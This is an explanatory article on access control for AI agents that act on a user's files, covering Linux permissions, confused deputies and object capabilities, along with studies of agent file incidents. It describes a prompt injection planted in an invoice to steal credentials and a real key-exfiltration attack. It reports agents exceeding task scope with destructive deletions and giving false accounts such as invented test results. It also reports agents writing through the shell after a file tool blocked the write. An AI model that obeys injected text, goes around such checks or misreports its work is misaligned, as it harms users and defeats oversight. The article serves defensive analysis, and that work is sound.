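# AI agents acting on a user's files: forwarded credentials, the confused deputy problem and access control

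## How an agent comes to act on a user's files

An AI agent consists of a language model, which chooses actions in a loop, and the software that carries them out. Many agents run on a person's own computer, where they write code, analyse data and edit whatever files the work involves. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are the most common kind. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that these agents have millions of users.

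An AI agent normally works with the access rights of the person who started it. If that person can delete a folder, so can the agent. Ordinary file permissions are based on the assumption that a program does roughly what the user who started it wants. That assumption is much weaker for an agent, because the model may misread the request or the agent may act on a sentence that a stranger put in a document. The operating system carries out the operation in either case. Access control, the rules and mechanisms that determine which programs may do what to which data, covers what can limit the damage and where in the machine the limit has to be enforced.

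A principal is a party that holds rights and to which a system attributes actions. It can be a user, a service or, in some designs, the agent itself. A program's authority is the set of operations it can cause to succeed, directly or indirectly. Authority can be wider than the program's own permissions, because a program without permission to write to a file may still be able to start another program that has it. A side effect is any change or disclosure outside the model, including writes, deletions, sent messages and reads that reveal a secret.

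### Ana's invoices

Suppose Ana keeps the books at a small firm and maintains a few of its scripts. She asks an agent on her Linux laptop to total the supplier invoices in a folder and save a summary on the team's shared drive. Outsiders wrote the invoices and sent them by email. One includes, under the payment terms, an instruction that any AI agent reading the invoice should copy Ana's cloud credentials into the summary.

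Ana's home directory holds several things her task doesn't need. One is a file of credentials, including the keys to the firm's online storage. The directory also holds her private SSH key, which logs her in to other machines, and a software project with hook scripts. Hooks are small programs that the version-control tool git runs automatically at set moments, such as just before it records a change.

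### From the sentence to the disk

The harness, the ordinary program around the model, receives Ana's sentence and sends it to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model cannot access the disk itself. It produces text, some of which is a tool call, a structured request such as "list this directory" or "read this file". The harness may ask Ana to approve the call. It then executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next call.

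OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a cycle that ends when the model sends the user a message instead of making another tool call. Ana's task might take twenty calls: one to list the folder, one for each invoice, and one to write the summary. Zhong and colleagues note that a session can run to hundreds of calls. Ana may read only the closing message, although the changed files are often the agent's main output.

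The operating system treats the harness as a process, which is a running program, like a text editor or a browser. The process accesses the disk through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open an invoice, it makes the call described in the Linux manual's *open(2)*, supplying a path and an access mode (read, write or both). The kernel follows the path one directory at a time and returns "permission denied" if the process lacks search permission on any of the directories. It then checks the requested mode against the file's permissions. If they allow it, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small integer that the process uses for later reads and writes.

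To handle that call, the kernel has a path, a mode and the identity of the calling process. The call doesn't include Ana's sentence, the text of the invoice or the model output that led to the request.

### Whose rights a process has

Linux represents that identity as a number. Every process carries several user and group IDs, and file access normally depends on the effective user ID. (Strictly, Linux uses a separate filesystem ID, which ordinarily has the same value.) A new process receives copies of its parent's IDs, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*. Ana's login session starts a terminal, the terminal starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, and the shell starts a Python script, so all of them run as Ana. Programs that an administrator has specially marked to run under another ID are an exception to this inheritance.

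Each file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. The bits form three sets, one for the owner, one for members of the group and one for everybody else. Each set has one bit for reading, one for writing and one for execution. On a directory, the execute bit grants permission to search it. According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel uses the owner's bits if the process's user ID equals the owner's. Otherwise, it uses the group's bits if the process belongs to the group, and the bits for everybody else if it doesn't. The administrator account, root, bypasses these restrictions.

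The permission bits on Ana's SSH key probably allow only her to read or write it. This protects the key from her colleagues, whose processes run under other user IDs, but not from her own agent, because the agent's process runs under her ID and the kernel applies the owner's bits.

Deleting a file requires write permission on the directory that contains it, regardless of the file's own permission bits. If the whole group can write to the team's folder, a process running as Ana can delete her colleagues' files as well as her own. The Linux manual's *unlink(2)* gives an exception for directories with the sticky bit set, where an ordinary process can delete a file only if its user owns the file or the directory. A file server may add its own rules.

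With typical settings, Ana's case looks like this:

| Object | What a process running as Ana can do | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder | Read, change and delete the invoices | Read them |
| Team folder on the shared drive | Create and change files, perhaps delete colleagues' files | Create one file |
| SSH key | Read, overwrite, delete | Nothing |
| Cloud credentials file | Read, overwrite, delete | Nothing |
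| Project with hook scripts | Rewrite scripts that git will later run | Nothing |

This kind of authority is ambient, meaning that a process gets it from the user it runs as and exercises it just by naming a file. Ana and any process with her ID can also change the permission bits on her files. The only rules they cannot change are mandatory ones, which an administrator or the system sets.

When the agent saves the summary, that file will belong to Ana too. The kernel sets a new file's owner to the effective user of the process that creates it, so the ownership record doesn't show whether Ana or the agent wrote the file.

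### File tools and the shell

Harnesses give the model two ways to access files, which differ in how much the harness can check. Built-in file tools perform common operations such as reading, editing and searching. The harness implements these tools, so it can check the path before an operation runs and refuse the operation. The shell tool runs any command the model writes, and the harness has only the command's text to check beforehand. Once the command starts, the resulting processes make system calls directly to the kernel, without going through the harness.

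According to the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Code, the harness enforces permission rules regardless of the model's instructions. A rule against reading a certain file covers the built-in tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file commands, such as `cat` and `head`. It does not cover a Python script that opens the file itself, or a text search across a whole directory that contains the file. If Ana forbids reads of her SSH key this way, the agent could still read the key through any other program on the machine that can open it.

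A command can also start programs that do not appear in it. Running git inside Ana's project may run the project's hook scripts, so Claude Code, in its manual approval mode, asks the user before it runs a command that changes directory and then calls git.

Removing the shell would close this gap but considerably limit what the agent can do. Built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations, and an agent that has to run tests or extract text from a PDF invoice usually needs some other program. Zhong and colleagues report that some recent designs instead give the model only a shell.

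Many harnesses can run shell commands in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around a process and its children, but not all do so by default. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* page, Codex runs local commands in a constrained environment by default. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off until someone turns it on. Anthropic explains that even then it covers only shell commands, while the built-in file tools stay outside it under the permission rules. An agent therefore has all of its user's authority unless someone has set up a restriction.

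### When a document gives the orders

The line in Ana's invoice can affect what the agent does because the harness puts the file's contents into the same input as Ana's request. Language models process trusted and untrusted text as a single stream of tokens, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this as a fundamental vulnerability. Indirect prompt injection occurs when someone places instructions in a file, page or message and an agent reads and follows them. The author of the invoice needs no account on Ana's laptop and no access to the model's internals. If the agent follows the line, it opens the credentials file and writes the contents to the shared drive, and Ana's permissions allow both actions.

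The same paper describes a real attack of this kind on Claude Code. A prompt hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a configuration file and send them to an outside server. The harness required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for the one the agent used.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would not work, because agents depend on such instructions, for example when they learn to use a tool from its documentation. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that an injection differs from a legitimate adjustment of the task in the provenance of the text and the scope of the change. In Ana's invoices, a note that all amounts exclude tax should change how the agent computes the total, but the line about credentials should have no effect.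 Both may come from the same supplier in the same file, in which case only scope distinguishes them, and judging scope requires knowing what Ana asked for.

Agents misuse file access more often through their own errors than because of hostile text. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of such misuse and attributed 168 of them to the model. In 130 of those, the model took a wrong action, such as deleting files it should have renamed, and in 21 it followed injected instructions. The reports came mostly from issue trackers, forums and social media, where people post the harm they have noticed, so secret leaks are probably under-counted. Even so, a defence that caught every injection would not have prevented most of these cases.

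### What a sound check requires

The standard for judging any mechanism that controls a program's access to files comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). This report to the US Air Force examined how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Its central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a subject (a user or program) to use an object (a file, program or device). One can picture the monitor's rules as a matrix, with subjects down the side, objects along the top and the permitted operations in the cells.

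Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch it off. It must always be invoked, because any programs that escape the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. Most of its code ran with memory checks suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole system as the checking mechanism did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze and test completely.

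The harness does poorly by these criteria. Its path rules do not run when a script opens a file directly. Its settings may be in Ana's home directory, where a process with her user ID can ordinarily rewrite them. Its filters on shell commands can also be large. Zhong and colleagues counted 5,600 lines of code for the default rules of one product. The kernel is a better candidate, because every attempt to open a file passes through it and Ana's processes cannot ordinarily alter it. But it fails on size, because a modern Linux kernel is far larger than GCOS III.

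An access check that works correctly can still enforce an unhelpful rule. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson required that a program's references stay within those authorised for the user on whose behalf it runs. An agent that copies Ana's credentials to the shared drive satisfies this requirement. Anderson was guarding against a malicious user trying to access other people's data, whereas Ana is an honest user whose own program has gone wrong. The access matrix allows a finer rule, because its rows can represent programs as well as people. But ordinary permission bits give the agent no row of its own, so the kernel applies Ana's.

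## The confused deputy: what it is and when an agent is one

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do something for a party that had no right to do it. The name comes from a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records in the 1970s, even though every access check worked as designed. Security researchers now apply the term to AI agents in two situations that need different defences, and some widely reported file losses fit neither.

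### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. The Fortran compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, where customers could run it. They could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

Tymshare's staff had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used. The compiler wrote them to the file (SYSX)STAT, whose name was part of its code. To make this possible, the staff gave the compiler a special right, the "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing records. The loss then took four steps:

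1. A customer who had learned the name (SYSX)BILL ran the compiler and gave that name for the debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had the home files license and allowed the request.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. The compiler could refuse to write to SYSX, but the programmers had written the code before that directory name existed, and somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. The compiler could refuse to write to BILL, but then the programmers would have to change it whenever someone added another sensitive file to the directory. The code that wrote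 the debugging output was correct at first, but became a vulnerability when the staff gave the compiler a new right for an unrelated purpose.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who had started it and the license. The programmers intended it to use the license to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output. But when the compiler asked to open a file, it could not indicate which authority it was using.

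Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of authority besides file access, so the fix did not generalise well.

A narrower license would not have solved the problem either. If the compiler had been allowed to write only to STAT, the billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics. Limiting a program to the rights it needs reduces the damage, but those rights can still be misused.

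### The definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal definition. A privilege is a pair (o, r) of an operation and a resource, such as (write, BILL). Priv(p) is the set of privileges that belong to a principal p. A confused deputy occurs when there are a requester U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the requester lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
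3. U sends a request to D;
4. D executes (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

An access matrix records who may do what, which is the information conditions 1 and 2 concern. It does not record who caused an operation, so it cannot show whether conditions 3 and 4 hold. Mark Miller, a designer of capability systems, remarked in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (2019) that most formal models of access control cannot express the problem. He also knew of no automated tool for finding likely cases.

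Taken literally, the four conditions also cover programs that are working as intended. A customer who runs the compiler has no right to write to STAT. The compiler has that right and uses it because the customer ran it, so all four conditions hold even when it writes only the ordinary statistics that Tymshare wanted. Gallo therefore adds two qualifications. The request must designate the resource, as the customer did by typing the name of the billing file. The requester must also lack the right to *cause* the action; lacking the right to perform it directly is not enough. A customer of an online shop cannot operate the bank's systems but is entitled to cause a payment, so a payment service that moves the money is not a confused deputy.

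Ana's invoices show why the second qualification matters. A supplier has no write access to the team's shared drive, but by sending an invoice it can legitimately add a figure to the summary that Ana's agent saves there. It would not be legitimate for the supplier to make the agent include Ana's credentials in that summary.

### A shared agent and a personal one

Suppose Ana's firm also runs one agent for all its staff, under an account that can read every folder on the file server. An employee without access to the payroll folder asks the agent for everybody's salary, and the agent provides it. This is Hardy's case with an agent in place of the compiler. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) define confused deputy attacks on agents this way, using the example of an HR database. The person asking has logged in properly but has no permission for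 the data, while the agent does. The remedy is to check the request against the employee's permissions instead of the agent's, which Tymshare's new system call made possible.

Ana's personal agent is different because it runs under her own user ID, so it has no right on her laptop that she lacks. If Ana is the requester, conditions 1 and 2 cannot both hold, and the agent cannot be a confused deputy there. But an outsider could still obtain her cloud credentials through the line in the invoice. The definition covers this case only if the requester is the author of the invoice and text that an agent reads and follows counts as a request.

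| Case | Requester | Privilege used | Does the requester have it? | Does the deputy have it? | Confused deputy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | Customer | Write to the billing file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared agent | Employee | Read the payroll folder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ana's agent | Ana | Read the cloud credentials | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ana's agent | Author of the invoice | Read the cloud credentials | No | Yes | Yes |

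Researchers disagree about whether to use the term here. Siu and colleagues define the requester as the authenticated user, so they classify the invoice as indirect prompt injection instead. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call prompt injection a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content uses the human user's authority. Under either label, checking the user's permissions protects the payroll folder from the employee but does not stop the supplier from misusing Ana's credentials, because her permissions allow everything the supplier wants.

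Ana's agent also cannot switch between authorities. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from multiple sources. Hardy's compiler had two authorities to choose between, whereas Ana's agent has only hers, although text from two parties influences how the agent uses it. The supplier has no account on the laptop, so the agent cannot try to open the credentials file with the supplier's permissions and be refused.

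Naming the supplier as the requester also makes the definition harder to apply. Since the supplier has no privileges on Ana's laptop, condition 1 holds for every file there. Whether the agent is a confused deputy then depends on whether the invoice caused the action and whether the supplier was entitled to cause it. In Hardy's case the cause was easy to see because the file name arrived as a parameter, but an agent's tool call does not show which part of the model's input led to it.

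Siu and colleagues describe the missing information as two functions. One identifies which inputs acted as instructions for a given action, and the other traces each input to its source. They present both as ideals that real defences can only approximate, because a defence has to infer the answers from the workings of a neural network. Surapani and colleagues likewise separate a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where content came from. Ana's invoice folder belongs in both records, because the agent has permission to read it and it is a source of untrusted text.

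Entitlement is also hard to judge. Siu and colleagues do not count it as an injection when an agent follows a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, since this serves the user's task. In their discussion, they do call it a violation when a recipe website tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to use, because only the user should choose the card. Under their formal condition for source authorization, however, an instruction from an outside source is authorized whenever the resulting action serves the user's task, and paying for the ingredients does. Gallo's wording gives a clearer answer. The website was not entitled to cause a choice of card, so an agent that obeys it is a confused deputy.

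### Mistakes and harmful requests

Many harmful file actions involve no outside party. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of how Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. The agent's command to delete three project folders also listed the user's home directory by accident. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reported a similar loss, in which the model mistook the home directory for a temporary backup. In both cases the user had the right to delete the files and nobody else asked for the deletion, so neither agent was a confused deputy.

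A case reported in September 2026 is less straightforward because the agent followed links to files unrelated to its task. According to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the post. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the project's software analysed historical stock-options data and that the agent was rebuilding a testing environment.

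Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account, which follows the developer's own analysis. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows directory links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed the junctions and deleted the files on the other side instead of removing the junctions themselves.

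The script logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. The deletion also damaged the local git history, and the developer had no current copy in a remote repository. Antipov notes that no one independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

On this account the agent was not a confused deputy. The developer made the request and had the right to delete the live files, and the request designated the mirror, not the live project. A clean-up program would be a confused deputy if somebody with fewer privileges than the program, and no rights to those files, had placed the junctions in a folder so that the program would follow them. The script could be identical in both cases, but the party who directed it to the files would have the right to delete them only in the first.

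The deletion does violate a stricter standard, which compares each action with the request instead of with everything the user may do. In Gallo's model, a principal making a request selects a subset of its privileges, C₀. Each later step may carry only privileges from the step before it, so C₁ ⊆ C₀, C₂ ⊆ C₁ and so on. If C₀ covers only the mirror, no later step can validly delete a live file. But the model takes C₀ as given, so somebody still has to translate "update the mirror" into a set of privileges. A rule that allowed deletion of any path beginning with the mirror's folder would have permitted the script's deletion, unless the check also resolved the junctions to their real locations.

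The definition also excludes harmful requests from the user. Suppose Ana, out of spite, tells her agent to delete a colleague's work from the team folder. If her permissions allow this, the agent is not a confused deputy, because she has the right to delete the files herself. Siu and colleagues treat harmful requests by an authenticated user as failures of task alignment, meaning that the agent pursues an objective it should have refused. A well-trained model might refuse, but Ana could still delete the files by hand. To prevent that, the firm has to change her permissions.

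### The argument for object capabilities

Hardy concluded from the Tymshare incident that programs should refer to files differently. Tymshare's system, like Unix, relied on ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues define as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a keyless door that opens by itself for anyone allowed through.

An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. (Linux's open file descriptors come close to this, and Capsicum builds a sandbox on them.) The argument that object capabilities prevent confused deputies has five steps:

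1. In a confused deputy attack, the requester supplies the name of a resource and the deputy supplies the authority to use it.
2. This can happen only if names and authority travel separately, so that a party can name something it has no right to use.
3. With object capabilities they travel together, because the reference is itself the right.
4. If a requester must designate a resource by handing over a capability, the requester already has the right, and condition 1 of the definition fails.
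5. The deputy's own capabilities play no part in handling the requester's resource, because the deputy uses them only where its code selects them.

If a deputy meets these conditions, requesters cannot make it misuse resources they have no right to use. In Hardy's fix, the compiler receives a capability for the statistics file, and each customer passes it a capability for the debugging output. A customer who cannot write to the billing file has no capability for that file to pass to the compiler. The compiler needs no list of forbidden names, and the system no longer has to work out whose authority applies.

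Access lists fail at the second step. Miller and colleagues point out that an access list belongs to a file and refers to users, so programs need a separate set of names to refer to files. Anyone can write down one of these names without having any right to the file it refers to.

The third step depends on keeping capabilities separate from ordinary data. In some systems a capability is a string of bits, like a password, and a program can copy it anywhere it can copy text. In most capability systems, the kernel or the language runtime keeps capabilities separate from data, so nothing a supplier types into an invoice can be a capability.

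Hardy had feared that storing all these references would take up most of a machine's storage, but he reports that in practice the capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special mechanisms. Hardy worked for Key Logic and helped build its capability system, KeyKOS, which he favoured, so this is not an independent assessment.

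### When the model chooses among capabilities

The fifth step is the weak one for AI agents because a language model chooses which capability to use while it runs, after it has read the invoice. The compiler's code fixed in advance which capability it would use for statistics. If Ana's agent has one capability for the summary file and another for her credentials, the supplier does not need to hand over a capability, because a sentence in the invoice may be enough to make the model pick the wrong one.

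In *Confused deputy*, a July 2026 mailing-list thread among designers of capability systems, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that such systems rule out confused deputies. William Leslie replied that they do not, because a programmer can put a deputy's capabilities in a lookup table and let the client choose one. Leslie added that a deputy is safe when it uses a capability that the client provided, since the client must then have authority over the resource.

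In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks, for programs in a small programming language, and showed formally that capabilities cannot prevent all such attacks. They also related this freedom to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted operations. An invoice has this kind of influence when it affects which capability the model chooses.

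In a reply in Karp's thread, Mark Miller says that a deputy that uses *only* capabilities to designate resources is not vulnerable, but he considers this restriction so severe that many normal deputies would fail it. His looser rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably safe if it does not engage in rights amplification, which means combining references to get more access than they give separately. He thinks most ordinary deputy code is safe in practice, even where this simple argument cannot prove it.

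That reassurance does not carry over easily to agents. Miller describes programs whose code fixes how a client's input may affect their choices. A language model reads and writes text, so even a harness built on capabilities has to label them for the model, and the model has to answer with a label. This is close to Leslie's lookup table, except that every document the agent reads can affect which label it chooses.

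Another designer, Douglas Crockford, argued in the same thread that no capability system can stop a deputy from giving its private key to someone who asks, but that capabilities make such situations easier to reason about. Ana benefits mostly from keeping the table short. If her agent starts with only read access to the invoice folder and write access to one new file, it cannot open the credentials mentioned in the invoice line, even if the model follows that line. Capability systems make such small grants practical because each running program can have its own set of rights, whereas systems with access lists usually give every program all the rights of a user account.

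The rights in a short table can still be misused, as could those under the narrower license at Tymshare. A supplier who cannot reach the credentials may still persuade the agent to report a false total for a competitor's invoice, using only the access the task requires. Some tasks also require a dangerous right. If Ana wanted the summary saved in the firm's online storage, the agent might need her cloud credentials in the same session in which it read the invoices.

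Gallo proves that no rule based only on the privilege can separate the good use from the bad one in such a session. Reading the credentials to upload the summary and reading them to obey the invoice are both (read, credentials), so such a rule must treat them alike. To tell them apart, a check on each tool call would have to consider what led to the call. Gallo leaves open how a system would establish this, and acknowledges that an agent under an attacker's influence could treat an action caused by a request as one it started itself.

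Ana could avoid part of the problem by giving the credentials to a separate upload program that accepts only the summary and always sends it to the same place. The agent that reads the invoices would then never hold the credentials, although a supplier could still influence the figures in the summary.

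## What happens when an agent holds all of a user's file access

Public reports of damaged files show some of what can happen when nobody restricts an agent's access. Experiments on agents show where limits on file access work and where they fail.

### The 290 reports

The first systematic study of how agents misuse file access, by Zhong and colleagues, drew on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Where several reports described one event, they kept the earliest, according to the *Study breakdown* page for YoloFS, the file system the team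 built in response.

Of 290 reports, 158 were classed as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a possible attack. The other 83 were classed as weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated impact. In one incident, an agent copied documents whose contents were still in Apple's iCloud, so it copied only empty placeholders. It then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents.

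The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their labels for impact and cause. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports, including the first 100, which let them compare its labels with their own. They reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions as they went. They do not give a rate of agreement in their description of the method, so small differences between categories deserve little weight.

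### What the agents damaged

The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports that lacked the relevant information. Overwriting was the most common harm, at 44%, so a guard against deletion alone would miss the largest group. Agents replaced source code with placeholder text, for instance, or cut files to zero length. Deletions made up 39% and leaks of secrets 17%.

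In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder where the user had started the agent. It affected system files in 15% of the reports, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. Users permanently lost all the affected data in 23% of the reports and part of it, such as work not yet committed to git, in 17%. The damage took substantial effort to repair in another 29%, often from backups, and was easy to undo in the remaining 31%.

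The agent's account was a poor guide to what had happened. In 68% of the reports that recorded its reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. If Ana reads only the agent's closing message, she may not learn that a file was damaged.

These percentages cover both real losses and demonstrations. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, almost a quarter of the 207 cases behind the impact figures are exploits, so the 17% for leaks is not the share of leaks among real losses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of agent failures, separates real losses from demonstrations. It counts a coding agent's deletion of a live database on Replit, a platform for building software, as realized harm. It lists an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot only as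 a demonstrated capability, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

### Causes in the model, the harness and the user

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports, and one report could have several.

| Where the cause lay | What went wrong | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Took a wrong action | 130 |
| | Did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| | Followed injected instructions | 21 |
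| Harness (218 reports) | A guardrail failed | 147 |
| | A fixed policy was too loose or too strict | 130 |
| User (105 reports) | Let every action through without review | 80 |
| | Approved a request that did not show its effect | 31 |

Prompt injection appears in about 7% of the reports. Among the reports of wrong actions, the model pursued the wrong goal in 76, went beyond the scope of the task in 50 and misused a tool in 27. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Another tried to delete a file named with a tilde and instead deleted the user's home directory, which is how the shell reads a tilde.

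Written rules often failed to prevent such actions. In 38 reports the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction was no longer in the model's input because the harness had shortened a long conversation to make room. Better instruction-following would not solve the second problem, because the model no longer receives the rule.

The most common guardrail failure, in 77 reports, was that a rule covered either the file tools or the shell and the agent used the other. Filters on the text of commands failed in 52 reports, and sandboxes suited the work poorly in 41. Strict settings also did harm indirectly. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Approval requests offered little help when they showed a command such as `python3 setup.py`, which doesn't reveal what the script does.

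The harness's total of 218 counts reports of faulty controls, not files that better controls would have saved. It includes weaknesses that had harmed nobody, and the list of reports contains complaints about approval requests that kept appearing after the user had turned them off.

### What public complaints leave out

Nobody can calculate the risk of a session from these reports, because the study includes only harmful sessions that somebody chose to publish and lacks the total number of sessions. The counts also can't be used to rank the products by risk. Claude Code may have more reports than Copilot because more people use it for this work, or because its users have a convenient public place to complain.

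Even the shares depend on what people notice. If users were five times as likely to report a deletion as a leak, the observed shares of 39% for deletions and 17% for leaks would correspond to more than twice as many leaks as deletions. The study's finding that 83% of users noticed the harm at once has the same weakness, because users who never notice a harm don't post about it.

Public reports also tend to lack the evidence needed to judge a mistake. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), another study based partly on GitHub issues, notes that users frequently omit their exact prompts. Without the prompt, a reader has to rely on the user's description of the request to judge whether the agent pursued the wrong goal.

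Some reports of agent incidents are wrong about the cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) checked 253 incident records against the most detailed sources available. It corrected 76, found 2 that the sources contradicted and could not confirm 7. In one case, a headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

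They then tested the causes given in the reports. For each case, they built an offline copy of the situation and a control that differed only in the hazard. For the Replit deletion, the hazard was a set of software tests that used the live database, while the control's tests used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the hazard, but the data stayed intact in all 15 control sessions.

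Across 108 such replications, agents built on five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. This is good evidence that the hazards cause the harm. These rates don't measure the risk in everyday use, because the researchers placed a hazard in the agent's path in every non-control session, and nobody knows how many ordinary folders contain one.

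Their results agree with the small share for prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, though this collection also covers payments and cloud servers. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both studies start from public reports and would miss a theft that nobody detected. In the replications, cases without an attacker produced more harm than cases of prompt injection for all five models. A defence that searches for injected instructions can't catch the cases without an attacker, because they contain no such instructions.

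### Agents compared with an operating system

Reports of damage do not show where in the software a limit was supposed to apply. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question by treating the agent as an operating system and looking for the protections an operating system would have. Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged mode, in which the kernel runs. The title is an analogy, since an agent's process has only its user's rights. It refers to the lack of any less privileged level inside the agent. Text from the user, a tool or a downloaded file reaches the same model, and the model's output takes effect with the user's full authority.

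The researchers took 116 mechanisms in 19 groups from standard textbooks on operating systems. They looked for a counterpart to each in product documentation, source code and published research, and gave it one or more of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 | Reading and writing files |
| Degraded | Present, but safe only while the model complies or nothing goes around the check | 26 | Path checks in a file tool |
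| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 | File permissions for the agent itself |
| Mutated | Exists but behaves differently | 14 | Edits based on an earlier reading of a file |
| Novel | Has no equivalent in an operating system | 9 | Tokens, a computing resource that is also money |

The counts add up to more than 116 because some mechanisms received two verdicts. The researchers used Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor to separate isomorphic mechanisms from degraded ones, so a rule that exists only in the model's prompt counts as degraded. Of the 12 mechanisms in the files and storage group, 9 were missing.

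Ana's laptop may still be protected when a mechanism is missing from the agent. Linux still applies her file permissions to the agent's process, and a sandbox may confine it further. The verdict means that there is no such protection inside the agent, such as a way to give the part of the work that reads invoices fewer rights than the part that writes the summary. For 84 of the 116 mechanisms in the map, the verdict rests only on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design, not on observation.

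### Where the path checks apply

Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the command-line versions of three coding agents. They chose mechanisms for which they could not tell from the documentation whether code or only the prompt enforced a limit. Each run began in a fresh container, an isolated environment, with no internet access. Because updates can change the results, they used fixed versions of Claude Code (2.1.289), Codex CLI (0.160.0) and Gemini CLI (0.62.0).

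In a scripted run, a fixed program issued the tool calls in place of the model. This shows whether the harness blocks an action, whatever a model might choose to do. In a real-model run, a language model received the task and decided how to carry it out. All three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, so that differences in behaviour would come from the products. Claude Code and Gemini CLI normally use their own companies' models and might behave differently with them.

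The researchers repeated each real-model test five times, which is enough to show that something can happen but not how often. When an event occurs in all n runs, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown rate, is n/(n + 1.96²). For five runs, this is 5/8.84, or about 57%. They therefore report that they saw no exception in five runs and do not claim that a result always holds.

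In the main experiment on files, each agent was asked to write a harmless marker file outside its workspace, the folder it was supposed to work in. In bypass mode, which turns off the usual permission checks, only Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write. A shell command could write there in all three products. With the real model and no attacker involved, Gemini CLI's agent completed its task by writing the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

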